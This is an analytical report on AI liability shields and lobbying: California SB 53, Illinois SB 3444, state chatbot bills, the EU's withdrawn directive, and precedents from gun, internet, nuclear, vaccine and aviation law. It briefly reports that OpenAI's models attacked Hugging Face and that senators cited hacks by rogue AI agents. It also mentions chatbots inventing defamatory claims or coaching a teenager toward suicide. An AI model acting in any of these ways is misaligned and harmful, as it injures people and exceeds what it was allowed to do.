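While the legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI asked Newsom to have California treat compliance with established federal and international frameworks "as sufficient for state law compliance". Chris Lehane made the request in a letter dated August 11, 2025, citing the EU's code of practice and OpenAI's testing work with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a hostile blog post by nomadsvagabonds, quotes the letter at length.

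Lehane argued that a state cannot evaluate national security risks without classified information. The blogger partly agreed, but pointed out that California doesn't need such information to require a public safety plan or an incident report. That is a good answer, because a federal test of whether a model can help build a weapon doesn't make the developer's safety plan public.

Six months later, SB 3444 offered the same European code and federal agreements as routes to immunity. This match and Senator Cunningham's description of the bill as OpenAI's initiative are good circumstantial evidence that the company influenced those clauses. The match is weaker evidence that OpenAI influenced the immunity itself. In the extracts from his letter, Lehane asks for relief from state regulation and mentions liability only to warn that a regime that "stifles innovation" would entrench large companies.

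In late August 2025, a California Assembly committee removed SB 53's requirement for outside audits and raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The higher threshold didn't help OpenAI, whose revenue was already far above it. Removing the audits saved the company work, but it endorsed an audit requirement in Illinois the next year.

By August 2026, OpenAI was asking California to make SB 53, which it had lobbied against, stricter. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wanted developers to monitor new models during training and strengthen their cybersecurity. OpenAI's own models had attacked Hugging Face the month before. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but might also be necessary. SB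 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, so the rules would hinder startups only if California extended them to smaller companies.

### Google and six chatbot bills

In early 2026, legislators in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho introduced chatbot safety bills that closely resembled a new Oregon law. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found that the bills departed from Oregon's law in similar ways. All but Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, which could exclude some Google and Meta products. They restricted lawsuits by victims, and the most restrictive let only the attorney general enforce the law. They also required companies to treat a user as a child only in narrow circumstances.

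Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes at a Hawaii hearing on March 18. The company did not answer Transformer's questions about its role in the drafting. An executive at Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google, said he had not seen a model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" from lawmakers.

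Matching exceptions in six states suggest a common source, and Google had an obvious interest in them. But legislators also copy one another, and may have copied these exceptions without hearing from Google. A Google draft that contained the exception and predated the first bill would be much stronger evidence of the company's influence.

The exemption matters more to families than the limit on suing under the bill. A parent could still sue an exempt company for negligence but could not cite a violation of the bill, because the bill would not have required the company to prevent outputs that encourage suicidal thoughts.

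### Why the EU withdrew its AI Liability Directive

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published a draft AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It was milder than the strict liability for operators of high-risk AI that the European Parliament had requested in 2020, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The draft would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* explains that courts could have requested evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presumed causation. If an applicant suspected that a hiring system had discriminated against her, a court could have helped her find out how it worked.

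In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the draft because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Some lawmakers and national governments resisted (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*), but the Commission formally withdrew it that October.

Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the AI Liability Directive, told IAPP that the Commission likely withdrew it because of pressure from industry lobbyists. The timing gives his suspicion some support, because the Commission had sent Parliament an updated text only seven months earlier. *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive following criticism from US Vice President* (Datta and Hartmann, 2025) linked the decision to a speech at a Paris summit. But the Commission adopted the work program containing the withdrawal on the day of the speech, so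 the speech probably came too late to matter, although American officials could have objected earlier.

The withdrawal also has a less dramatic explanation. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that national governments had never shown much interest in the draft and that the EU was already extending its product liability rules to software. Digital Watch's *EU delays AI liability directive due to stalled negotiations* reports that technology companies argued those rules were enough. According to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025), Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the directive would have fragmented the law across member states. Her argument is not very convincing, since fault rules already differed between countries and withdrawing the draft left them that way.

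To call the withdrawal capture, a critic would have to show that the public lost and that industry caused the withdrawal. The new product rules cover physical injury from defective software but not discrimination, so the rejected job applicant is worse off without the directive. That loss has to be weighed against the cost of a second set of rules. The evidence that industry caused the withdrawal has a larger gap. Industry wanted the draft gone, but governments' indifference alone could have ended it. Commission records showing that officials expected an agreement until companies intervened would support Voss's account.

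### Who opposes liability shields?

George Stigler's theory predicts that a few companies will organize better than the many people they might injure. But plaintiffs' lawyers usually earn a share of what their clients recover, so they have as direct a stake in a liability shield as developers do. State attorneys general also have their own suits against OpenAI to protect. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) suggests that the growing number of suits could push Congress to set safety standards. The suits could also push developers to lobby harder for preemption.

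Children's advocates have lobbied against both weak bills and immunity. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media told Axios' *AI+ Government* that a weak federal law that preempted the states would be a "nonstarter", and the Young People's Alliance promoted an alternative to the Hawaii chatbot bill. Insurers' interests are mixed, because a shield would reduce the claims they pay but also give developers less reason to buy insurance.

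Opponents of the AI industry can have selfish motives too. Ball warns that lawyers, teachers, healthcare workers and media companies might use regulation to protect their incomes from AI.

Voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026, Stan reported. The votes were about local data centers rather than negligence law, but they may make legislators wary of openly favoring AI companies.

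Some members of Congress want to increase liability. In September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, senators from both parties said makers and users of advanced models should face civil and criminal liability when the models are misused. They argued this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue AI agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

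Developers also oppose one another, as when Anthropic fought SB 3444, but that may not last. In *How Big Tech is trying to shut down California’s AI rules*, a news story reposted on a California state senator's website, Ball predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and even Meta could agree on a federal policy. He thought they would agree most easily on one that shields developers from most liability if they follow technical standards.

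### Which shields have passed?

Developers have won few of the protections that legislators and officials have proposed since 2024. The table covers the main proposals, and the hundreds of state AI bills probably include others.

| Protection | What it would limit | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI Act defense (2024) | Enforcement by the attorney general | Enacted, then postponed before it took effect |
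| Texas defense (2025) | Enforcement by the attorney general | In force |
| Utah mental health chatbot defense (2025) | Certain claims against suppliers that file and follow a safety policy | Enacted |
| Ten-year moratorium (2025) | State AI laws, perhaps including negligence | Removed by the Senate, 99–1 |
| SB 813, original version (2025) | Injury and property claims against certified developers | Not enacted in that form |
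| RISE Act (2025) | Claims over errors in tools that professionals use | Not enacted |
| SB 3444 (2026) | Negligence and strict liability claims after a catastrophe | Stalled without a committee vote |
| White House proposal on third-party crimes (2026) | Penalties, and perhaps damages, for crimes that users commit | Not enacted |
| Great American AI Act (2026 draft) | Claims against auditors after a catastrophe | Not enacted |

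Legislators have enacted three of the nine bills, and none of those three gives developers general protection from negligence suits. The other six would have, or might have, protected developers more. This record is evidence against the idea that the industry gets whatever liability law it wants.

Developers also benefit when a bill that would increase their liability fails. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the Commission withdrew its directive, and Congress has not passed the AI LEAD Act or Senator Blackburn's draft. In most of the United States, someone injured by an AI system still has to rely on tort law that predates it.

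## What followed when gun makers and internet platforms were shielded?

Internet platforms have had a broad liability shield since 1996, and gun makers have had one since 2005. Congress did not create another way to pay the people whose claims these shields blocked, as it had for people injured by vaccines. Both shields deal with harm that someone else does with a company's product or service, much as a criminal might use an AI model to do harm.

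### The suits that led to the gun industry's shield

In 1998 Chicago sued 22 gun manufacturers, 12 gun stores and four distributors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025). Chicago argued that the industry had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with public health or safety, and driven up city spending on police and hospitals. New Orleans focused on design, claiming that manufacturers had neglected technology that would stop anyone but a gun's owner from firing it.

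Courts disagreed about these suits. The Illinois Supreme Court rejected Chicago's in 2004, but the Ohio Supreme Court had let a similar suit by Cincinnati continue. Supporters of a federal shield warned that one successful suit could destroy the gun industry. Senator Jack Reed replied that only 57 of the 10 million tort suits filed between 1993 and 2003 had involved the industry. That comparison understates the danger to the companies, because one large city could claim more in damages than hundreds of individual victims.

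The National Rifle Association (NRA), which represents gun owners, and the National Shooting Sports Foundation (NSSF), the industry's trade association, lobbied for the shield. The bill's Senate sponsor, Larry Craig, sat on the NRA's board. In March 2004 senators amended an earlier version to extend the ban on assault weapons and require background checks at gun shows. The NRA then turned against the bill, and the Senate defeated it 90–8. Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act the next year without either amendment.

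That sequence is better evidence of a lobby's power than anything yet public about the AI bills. It does not prove capture by the industry, because the NRA also had millions of members who voted, and a senator who followed its advice may have been thinking of gun owners rather than gun makers.

### What the act bars, and what it leaves

The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act bars suits over harm "resulting from the criminal or unlawful misuse" of a gun, and required courts to dismiss those already pending. It protects federally licensed manufacturers and dealers, ammunition sellers and trade associations. The United States Code's *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms* (2022) lists six exceptions.

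| Suit that can still go ahead | Main limit |
|---|---|
| Against someone convicted of supplying a gun for use in a serious crime | Only a person whom that crime directly harmed can sue |
| For negligent entrustment (supplying a gun to someone likely to misuse it) or negligence per se | Only against a seller, which excludes manufacturers |
| For violating a statute on the sale or marketing of guns | The violation must be knowing and a proximate cause of the harm |
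| For breach of contract or warranty | The breach must concern the purchase of the gun |
| For a defect in design or manufacture | Fails if someone fired the gun by a deliberate act that was a crime |
| By the U.S. attorney general, to enforce federal gun laws | Victims cannot bring it |

The act's exception for defects covers less than it appears to. In *Adames v. Sheahan* (2009), a boy removed the magazine from his father's pistol, thought this had unloaded it, and shot and killed his friend. The friend's parents argued that the pistol should have been designed not to fire without its magazine. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the act barred their claim because the boy had pulled the trigger deliberately and his recklessness was a crime.

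Senator Carl Levin had gotten an earlier version of the bill amended to allow suits over a company's own recklessness or gross negligence, but Congress left the amendment out of the final act. The act thus gives companies more protection than Illinois SB 3444, which still allowed suits over recklessness. It also applies to a single death, whereas SB 3444 applied only to catastrophes.

Most of the litigation has concerned the third exception, which covers a company that knowingly violated "a State or Federal statute applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns. Courts call this the predicate exception because the plaintiff must show an underlying violation, known as the predicate. Everytown Law's *Predicate Exception*, a guide for plaintiffs' lawyers, compares the exception to a key that unlocks the courthouse door. The exception creates no claim, so the plaintiff must also have an ordinary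 one, such as negligence.

The exception works best when a company has broken a specific rule. In *Williams v. Beemiller*, a student who had been shot alleged that a dealer sold 87 handguns to a trafficker in one transaction. Federal law requires accurate records of who is really buying a gun. A New York appeals court let the suit continue in 2012 because the student had alleged knowing violations of those rules.

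### How courts read the word "applicable"

New York City had sued gun suppliers for supplying the illegal market. The city relied on a state law that criminalizes endangering the public through unreasonable conduct. That law does not mention guns, but the city argued that it was "applicable" to gun sales because a court could apply it to them. The suppliers replied that the exception covered only statutes written expressly for guns.

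In *City of New York v. Beretta* (2008), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both readings. It held that a statute qualifies if it expressly regulates firearms, if courts have applied it to gun sales, or if it clearly concerns such sales. The nuisance law the city relied on met none of these tests, so the suit ended.

A year later the Ninth Circuit used similar reasoning against the victims of a white supremacist, Buford Furrow. In 1999 Furrow wounded five people at a Jewish community center in California and then killed a postal worker, Joseph Ileto. The victims alleged that Glock and other companies deliberately made more guns than lawful buyers wanted, knowing that the surplus would reach criminals. In 2003 the same court had ruled that these were valid negligence and nuisance claims under California law.

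California has written its general negligence rule into its civil code, so the victims argued that the companies had violated a statute. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *Ileto v. Glock* (2009). It observed that nobody who asks for the rules "applicable" to basketball expects to hear the laws of physics, although they do apply to the game. The victims lost their claims against Glock and its distributor, and could continue against a Chinese manufacturer only because it had no federal license and so fell outside the act's definition of a manufacturer.

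The Connecticut Supreme Court read "applicable" much more broadly in *Soto v. Bushmaster* (2019). Families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 had sued over the marketing of the rifle the gunman used, alleging that advertisements promoted it for "waging war and killing human beings". The predicate statute was Connecticut's ban on unfair trade practices, which covers every kind of business. The court held that the word mainly means capable of being applied, and noted that earlier cases had applied the ban to gun sales.

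The families settled with Remington, the main defendant, for $73 million in 2022. Remington had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and again in 2020, so the money came from its insurers. Because they settled, the families never had to prove at trial that the advertising influenced the gunman, which would have been difficult.

### Mexico's suit and the case for the shield

Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers and a distributor in 2021, alleging that they aided illegal sales to traffickers who supplied drug cartels. Knowingly aiding such a sale violates federal law, so Mexico invoked the predicate exception.

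The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Mexico in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025). The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces much of Justice Elena Kagan's opinion. Mexico had not identified any particular illegal sale, or even the dealers responsible. The manufacturers sold to independent distributors and treated lawbreaking dealers the same as others. Kagan accepted that the manufacturers knew some guns reached traffickers and could have done more to stop it, but wrote that a company aids a crime only if it tries to make the crime succeed. She added that an exception to gun makers' protection from suits broad enough to allow Mexico's case "would swallow most of the rule".

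On that reasoning, an AI developer that sells the same access to everyone would not be aiding its criminal customers merely because it knows they exist. A victim could still sue the developer for negligence, which requires no intention to help, but the gun act removes that option for victims of gun crime.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the opinion and gave the best defense of the act. She wrote that activists had used lawsuits to demand safety measures that legislatures had declined to require, and that Congress wanted elected lawmakers to decide which duties gun companies owe. Justice Scalia's point about juries in *Riegel* applies here too, since lawful gun owners are not represented in court. The NSSF's lawyer, Lawrence Keane, argued that Congress acted "to prevent baseless litigation from bankrupting an entire industry" (JURIST's *US federal appeals court upholds New York law allowing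 lawsuits* (2025)).

These arguments are stronger against a city trying to change an entire industry than against a wounded person with an ordinary negligence claim. Legislatures rarely list every precaution a company should take, because they expect negligence law to cover the rest. Keane's argument is also weaker where the claims are sound, and the Ninth Circuit had found that Ileto's family had a valid claim.

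There is little evidence about the act's wider effects. The Congressional Research Service cites one study that found the act increased the production and sale of handguns but hardly changed sales of long guns. Other events also affected demand for handguns in those years, including a 2008 Supreme Court ruling that individuals have a right to own them.

### States write laws to fit the exception

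If legislatures are supposed to set the gun industry's duties, a state can respond to the act by passing its own law, as New York did in 2021. The law requires gun companies to use "reasonable controls and procedures" to keep their products from unlawful buyers and users, for example by screening for people who buy on a trafficker's behalf. It also prohibits the companies from knowingly or recklessly endangering the public, and lets injured people sue.

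The NSSF and 14 companies challenged the law before anyone had enforced it. They argued that a predicate statute must impose concrete obligations, and that a general duty to be reasonable merely restored the suits Congress had banned. The Second Circuit upheld the law in *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. James* (2025) because the law expressly regulates firearms and so passes the test from *Beretta*.

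Judge Dennis Jacobs agreed reluctantly, complaining that Congress had closed a door and New York had found a way to "jimmy a window". He also pointed out that New York's law covers recklessness, but the federal exception requires a knowing violation, so victims' suits based only on recklessness may still fail. On June 15, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the industry's appeal, according to the docket for *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. James* (2026).

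Illinois has a similar statute, and Chicago is relying on it in a new suit against Glock, according to the City of Chicago's *Motion for Leave to File Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025). The gun industry counts 11 states that allow suits based on what it calls unspecified "reasonable" standards, according to The Shooting Wire's *NSSF Praises SHOT Act Introduction to End Frivolous Public Nuisance Lawsuits* (2026).

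The industry has now asked Congress to narrow the exception. Under the discussion draft of the U.S. Senate's *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act* (2026), a state statute would qualify only if it imposes "specific and concrete obligations" on gun companies and nothing else. New York's duty to be reasonable and Connecticut's trade practices law probably would not qualify. The draft would also end pending suits and make plaintiffs who lose because of the immunity pay the company's legal fees. The NSSF endorsed the bill, according to *Crapo Joins Cornyn, Senate GOP Colleagues to Introduce Bill to Increase Protections*, from Senator Crapo's office.

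Senator John Cornyn introduced the U.S. Senate bill on June 11, 2026. Its cosponsors include Cynthia Lummis, who wrote the RISE Act, and Marsha Blackburn, whose draft AI legislation would expand developers' liability. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted that month contains much of the same text and adds a finding that litigation threatens an arms industry "critical to national security". AI developers could make the same argument for their own protection from suits.

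### How Section 230 grew

Section 230 was a response to a perverse result of two court rulings: an online service could reduce its legal risk by not moderating at all. In 1991 a federal court held that CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory newsletter on its service because it had not known what the newsletter contained. Four years later a New York court treated another service, Prodigy, as the publisher of an anonymous post accusing a brokerage firm of fraud. The court reasoned that Prodigy had made itself responsible by screening its message boards for offensive material.

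Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden wrote Section 230 to fix that. Its main sentence provides that no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider", which usually means a user. A separate provision protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. The main sentence does not mention negligence or what happens once a service knows that a post is false.

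Kenneth Zeran's case raised that question almost at once. In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted advertisements on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts that joked about the attack, and gave Zeran's phone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the advertisements, received death threats and, at one point, an abusive call about every two minutes. AOL removed the first post after he complained, but new ones kept appearing, and nobody ever identified the author.

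Zeran accused AOL of negligence in responding too slowly. Under traditional defamation law, distributors such as bookstores, unlike publishers, are liable only if they know or have reason to know that what they sell is defamatory. Section 230 mentions only publishers, so Zeran argued that AOL could still be liable as a distributor once he had told it about the posts.

In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the Fourth Circuit held that a distributor is one kind of publisher, and that Section 230 therefore protects both. The court feared that liability after notice would make services delete whatever anyone complained about, and would discourage them from looking for harmful posts, since finding one would give them knowledge of it. Other courts adopted this reading and later used it to dismiss many claims besides defamation. Justice Clarence Thomas criticized the reading in 2020, arguing that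 Congress could easily have named distributors if it had meant to protect them.

The platforms' best argument for *Zeran* is that it protects their users. If a restaurant owner complains that a review calling the soup cold is defamatory, the website cannot check whether the soup was cold. If leaving the review up could lead to a lawsuit and deleting it carries no such risk, the site will delete it, even if the review is true. A small forum could not afford to investigate every complaint, or to defend even a suit that it would win. The person who wrote the post remains liable, though that did not help Zeran.

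Copyright law suggests that liability after notice is workable. Section 230 does not cover copyright, and since 1998 a platform that hosts infringing material has generally been able to avoid damages by removing it promptly after a valid complaint. Large platforms have done well under that rule, but people have also used false complaints to suppress lawful criticism, much as the *Zeran* court feared.

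### Suing over the design instead of the post

Plaintiffs have made more progress by blaming a platform's design, though the early results were discouraging. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend created fake profiles of him on the dating app Grindr, and more than a thousand men came to his home and workplace expecting sex. Herrick argued that the app was defective because it lacked effective safeguards against impersonation. The Second Circuit ruled for Grindr in 2019 because his injuries came from what another user had posted.

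In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed a claim that did not depend on what any user posted. Three young men had died in a crash after their car reached 123 miles per hour, and one of them had been using a Snapchat filter that displayed his speed. Their parents alleged that the filter encouraged reckless driving. The court held that the parents were suing Snap as the maker of a product, because Snap could have made the filter safer without changing or removing anything its users wrote.

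Judges have since had to decide, feature by feature, which claims against apps Section 230 bars. In November 2023 the federal judge overseeing hundreds of suits against social media companies allowed claims about weak age checks and parental controls. But she held that Section 230 barred claims about endless feeds and recommendation algorithms, because she considered these ways of publishing users' posts. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a separate case, brought by a young woman who said their apps had addicted her as a child.

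Appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230 covers algorithmic recommendations. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit let a mother sue after TikTok's algorithm showed her ten-year-old daughter a video of a choking "challenge" and the girl died attempting it. The court considered the recommendation TikTok's own speech. The Fourth Circuit, which decided *Zeran*, held in 2025 that Section 230 protected Facebook from a suit over its algorithm, because arranging other people's posts is part of publishing them.

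### Does Section 230 cover what an AI model writes?

Section 230 protects a service only against claims over someone else's content, and anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing content counts as a provider of it. When ChatGPT answers a question, OpenAI's system generates the words, so on the most natural reading OpenAI is at least partly responsible for them. Cox and Wyden have both said they do not think their law covers generative AI.

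A developer can respond that the content came from the user's prompt and the human writing on which it trained the model. Older cases about search engines give this argument some support. In 2016 the Sixth Circuit protected Google over a search preview whose words all came from another website. The preview ran together text about two unrelated court cases and seemed to accuse a man of a crime against a child.

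Protection therefore probably depends on what the model did. A developer has a reasonable claim to Section 230 if its chatbot quotes a false accusation word for word from a news site, but a very weak one if the chatbot invents the accusation. Summaries fall in between, since a model shortening a story can turn "police questioned and released him" into "police arrested him."

Early cases have done little to settle whether Section 230 protects AI developers. Character Technologies did not rely on it in the Garcia case, while OpenAI included it among its defenses in the Raine case. OpenAI has also won a case without it. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025 under ordinary defamation law, partly because the journalist had not believed the answer.

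Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2023 to exclude generative AI from Section 230, but it expired without passing. In December 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham proposed a bill that would repeal the entire section two years after the bill became law. Repeal would expose platforms to suits over users' posts but would change less for AI developers, whose claim to the protection is already doubtful.

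### What similar wording could do in an AI law

Courts can stretch a general term well beyond the problem that prompted it, as they did with "publisher". Suppose legislators tried to protect developers from defamation suits by providing that no developer "shall be treated as the author" of a model's output. Developers would soon argue that this also bars a suit over a chatbot that coached a teenager toward suicide, because the claim depends on what the chatbot wrote. The parents could cite *Lemmon* and sue over missing crisis safeguards, but they might spend years establishing that their claim was about the chatbot's design.

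The gun cases show a different danger. When a law bars most suits and leaves one useful exception, nearly every victim's case depends on that exception. A law might, for example, bar suits over criminal misuse of an AI model unless the developer "knowingly violated a statute applicable to AI models". If a poisoner then used a model whose developer had cut short the safety tests it promised, the victims could not rely on a general negligence statute under the reasoning in *Ileto*, but they might rely on a consumer protection law under *Soto* if the developer had advertised the model as safe.

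California's SB 53 would be a better predicate because it expressly regulates AI developers, and a large developer that cut short the tests it had promised would violate it. The victims would still have to prove that the developer knew it was breaking the law, which is difficult if managers never checked whether staff had finished the tests. People injured in a state without such a statute might have no predicate at all. If Congress later preempted SB 53, Californians would lose their predicate too, even if the exception itself stayed the same.

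## When has limiting liability served the public?

The gun and internet laws barred claims and left many victims with nobody to pay them. Congress did better when it created other ways to pay people injured by nuclear accidents and vaccines, and when it protected makers of small aircraft and suppliers of implant materials only from certain suits. These laws are the best precedents AI developers can cite.

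### How nuclear operators insure one another

In the 1950s the federal government wanted private companies to build nuclear power plants. The companies hesitated because one accident could bankrupt them and insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. A 1957 government study estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion in property damage.

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. It required operators of large nuclear plants to buy all the private insurance they could get, added up to $500 million of federal money, and capped total liability for an accident at the sum of the two. The arrangement was supposed to last ten years, until insurers had enough experience to take over. But Congress has repeatedly renewed it, and in 1975 began replacing the federal money with contributions from the industry.

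The table shows who would pay for a nuclear accident today, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors.

| Source of money | Who pays | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the plant that had the accident | $500 million |
| Deferred premiums | The operators of all 95 reactors in the pool | $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion |
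| Surcharge, if a court finds that claims may exceed those amounts | The same operators | $7.9 million per reactor |
| Further relief | Taxpayers or others, if Congress decides to provide it | None set |

The industry's liability is capped at the total of the first three rows, about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Operators owe the deferred premiums only after an accident, whether at their own plant or someone else's. A utility in Arizona would have to help pay for a disaster in Pennsylvania, so it has a reason to care how safely other operators run their plants.

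The act also channels liability, meaning the operator's coverage pays on behalf of whoever was at fault. If a faulty valve releases radiation, the neighbors can collect from the same fund whether the valve's maker, the builder or the operator was to blame. Since 1966, operators have also had to give up the defense that they were not at fault, but only for accidents the NRC declares extraordinary.

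When the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania had a partial meltdown in 1979, insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million, including legal costs. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not declare the accident extraordinary, and the well-funded insurance pool did not help residents who blamed radiation for their illnesses. Courts rejected their claims because they could not prove enough exposure to have caused the illnesses.

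The act is also much better at compensating victims than at deterring accidents. Suppose the operator of one reactor could buy the $20 million safeguard described earlier, which cuts the chance of a $3 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. Private insurers would pay the first $500 million of the damage. The operators of the 95 reactors would split the other $2.5 billion, about $26 million per reactor, so the safeguard would save this operator only about $260,000 in expected contributions. The operator might buy it anyway, because an accident could destroy its reactor, but the public relies mainly on the NRC to require such safeguards. The commission can refuse a license or shut down a plant.

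Critics call the cap a subsidy because the industry pays nothing for damage above it. The subsidy's value is the expected damage above the cap, and estimates vary widely. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor per year under the rules adopted in 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes later corrected an error in that calculation and got about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000.

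The dispute is hard to settle because the size of the subsidy depends on how likely a very rare accident is. An accident that caused $100 billion in damage would exceed the cap by $83.7 billion. If the chance of such an accident is one in 100,000 per reactor per year, the subsidy is worth $837,000 a year for each reactor, but if the chance is one in 10,000, it is worth $8.4 million.

The Supreme Court upheld the cap in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), partly because victims got an assured fund in exchange. Because the act expires periodically, Congress has been able to improve those terms. Before the latest renewal, the NRC had to report on the state of the industry, advances in safety and the availability of private insurance. Congress then extended the act to the end of 2065, so a measure meant to last ten years will have lasted 108, and it won't come up for renewal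 again for decades.

### A fund for people injured by vaccines

In the early 1980s parents began suing the makers of a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, which they blamed for seizures and brain damage. Manufacturers faced nine such suits between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market, and the third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, shortages followed. These endangered more people than the companies and their customers, because an unvaccinated child can infect others.

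The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 created a fund to compensate people injured by vaccines. A tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents now finances it. An injured person files a petition against the government and does not have to prove that anyone was careless. If the injury appears in an official table and began within a set time after vaccination, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves otherwise. For other injuries, the petitioner must show that the vaccine was more likely than not the cause. The fund usually pays the petitioner's lawyer even if the claim fails, which makes it easier to find a lawyer.

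By August 1, 2026, the program had decided 26,670 petitions and compensated 13,310 of them, according to HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026), a report from the health agency that runs it. Payments totaled about $5.6 billion, and the average award was about $378,000 before legal fees. Among decided petitions filed from 2006 to 2024, 74% succeeded, which came to about two awards per million doses distributed. These figures do not measure how often vaccines cause injuries, because about 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine was to blame. A decision takes two to three years on average.

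People must seek compensation from the fund before they can sue a manufacturer, and the Supreme Court has left them few grounds to sue. Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures in 1992 after receiving the vaccine at six months old. The government removed her condition from the table a month before her parents filed their petition, so they had to prove causation without the presumption, and they could not. They then sued the manufacturer, arguing that it could have used a safer design.

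The act protects manufacturers from liability for a vaccine's "unavoidable" side effects if the vaccine was properly prepared and carried proper warnings. Hannah's parents argued that a side effect is avoidable if a better design would have prevented it. The Supreme Court ruled against them 6–2 in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Justice Scalia reasoned that a manufacturer could always have designed a vaccine differently, so the parents' reading would leave manufacturers with very little protection.

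Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that nobody would now make manufacturers improve their designs as science advances. The FDA decides whether a vaccine is safe and effective, but it does not require the safest possible design. The tax adds no pressure either, because it does not rise for a manufacturer whose vaccine injures more people.

### Why the pandemic fund pays so few people

A separate law from 2005 gives immunity to those who make, distribute or administer products such as vaccines and drugs for a declared public health emergency, except for willful misconduct. People injured by these products can apply to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, which has paid hardly anyone. The Great American AI Act borrows the 2005 law's wording to protect AI auditors.

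By June 1, 2026, the program had decided 8,004 claims and found 149 eligible, less than 2%, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). It had paid only 90 of them. Another 6,756 claims were waiting for a decision.

Applicants have one year to file, compared with three for most claims to the childhood vaccine fund. They need "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence" unless their injury fits an official table. The program does not pay for a lawyer or for pain and suffering, and applicants cannot appeal to a court.

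Some of these claims were surely unfounded, since hundreds of millions of people received COVID-19 vaccines and many fell ill soon afterward for other reasons. But nearly three quarters of the denials were for missing medical records or a missed deadline. About 8% succeeded among the claims that the program either found eligible or rejected for lack of proof. Replacing lawsuits with a fund can therefore leave victims with almost nothing, depending on the fund's deadline and standard of proof.

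### Older aircraft and more careful pilots

Sales of small private planes in the United States fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994. Planes last for decades, and manufacturers could be sued over any they had ever built. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found that the industry's liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and blamed those expenses for a 90% drop in sales. They estimate that liability raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000, because owners kept flying old planes. Recession and high fuel prices also hurt sales, so lawsuits may not explain the whole decline.

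The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most suits against manufacturers over planes with fewer than 20 seats once the plane, or the part at fault, was 18 years old. People hurt on the ground could still sue, as could anyone who showed that the manufacturer had knowingly hidden the relevant danger from federal regulators. Cessna, which had stopped making small piston planes, resumed production after the act passed.

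The age limit also created an unusual experiment. A manufacturer cannot redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago, so any change in safety when the plane passes that age must come from its owner or pilot. Helland and Tabarrok's *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2008) compared planes on either side of the age limit, before and after the law, allowing for each plane's age, model and year of manufacture. It used records from 1982 to 2003 on a sample of 20,000 aircraft.

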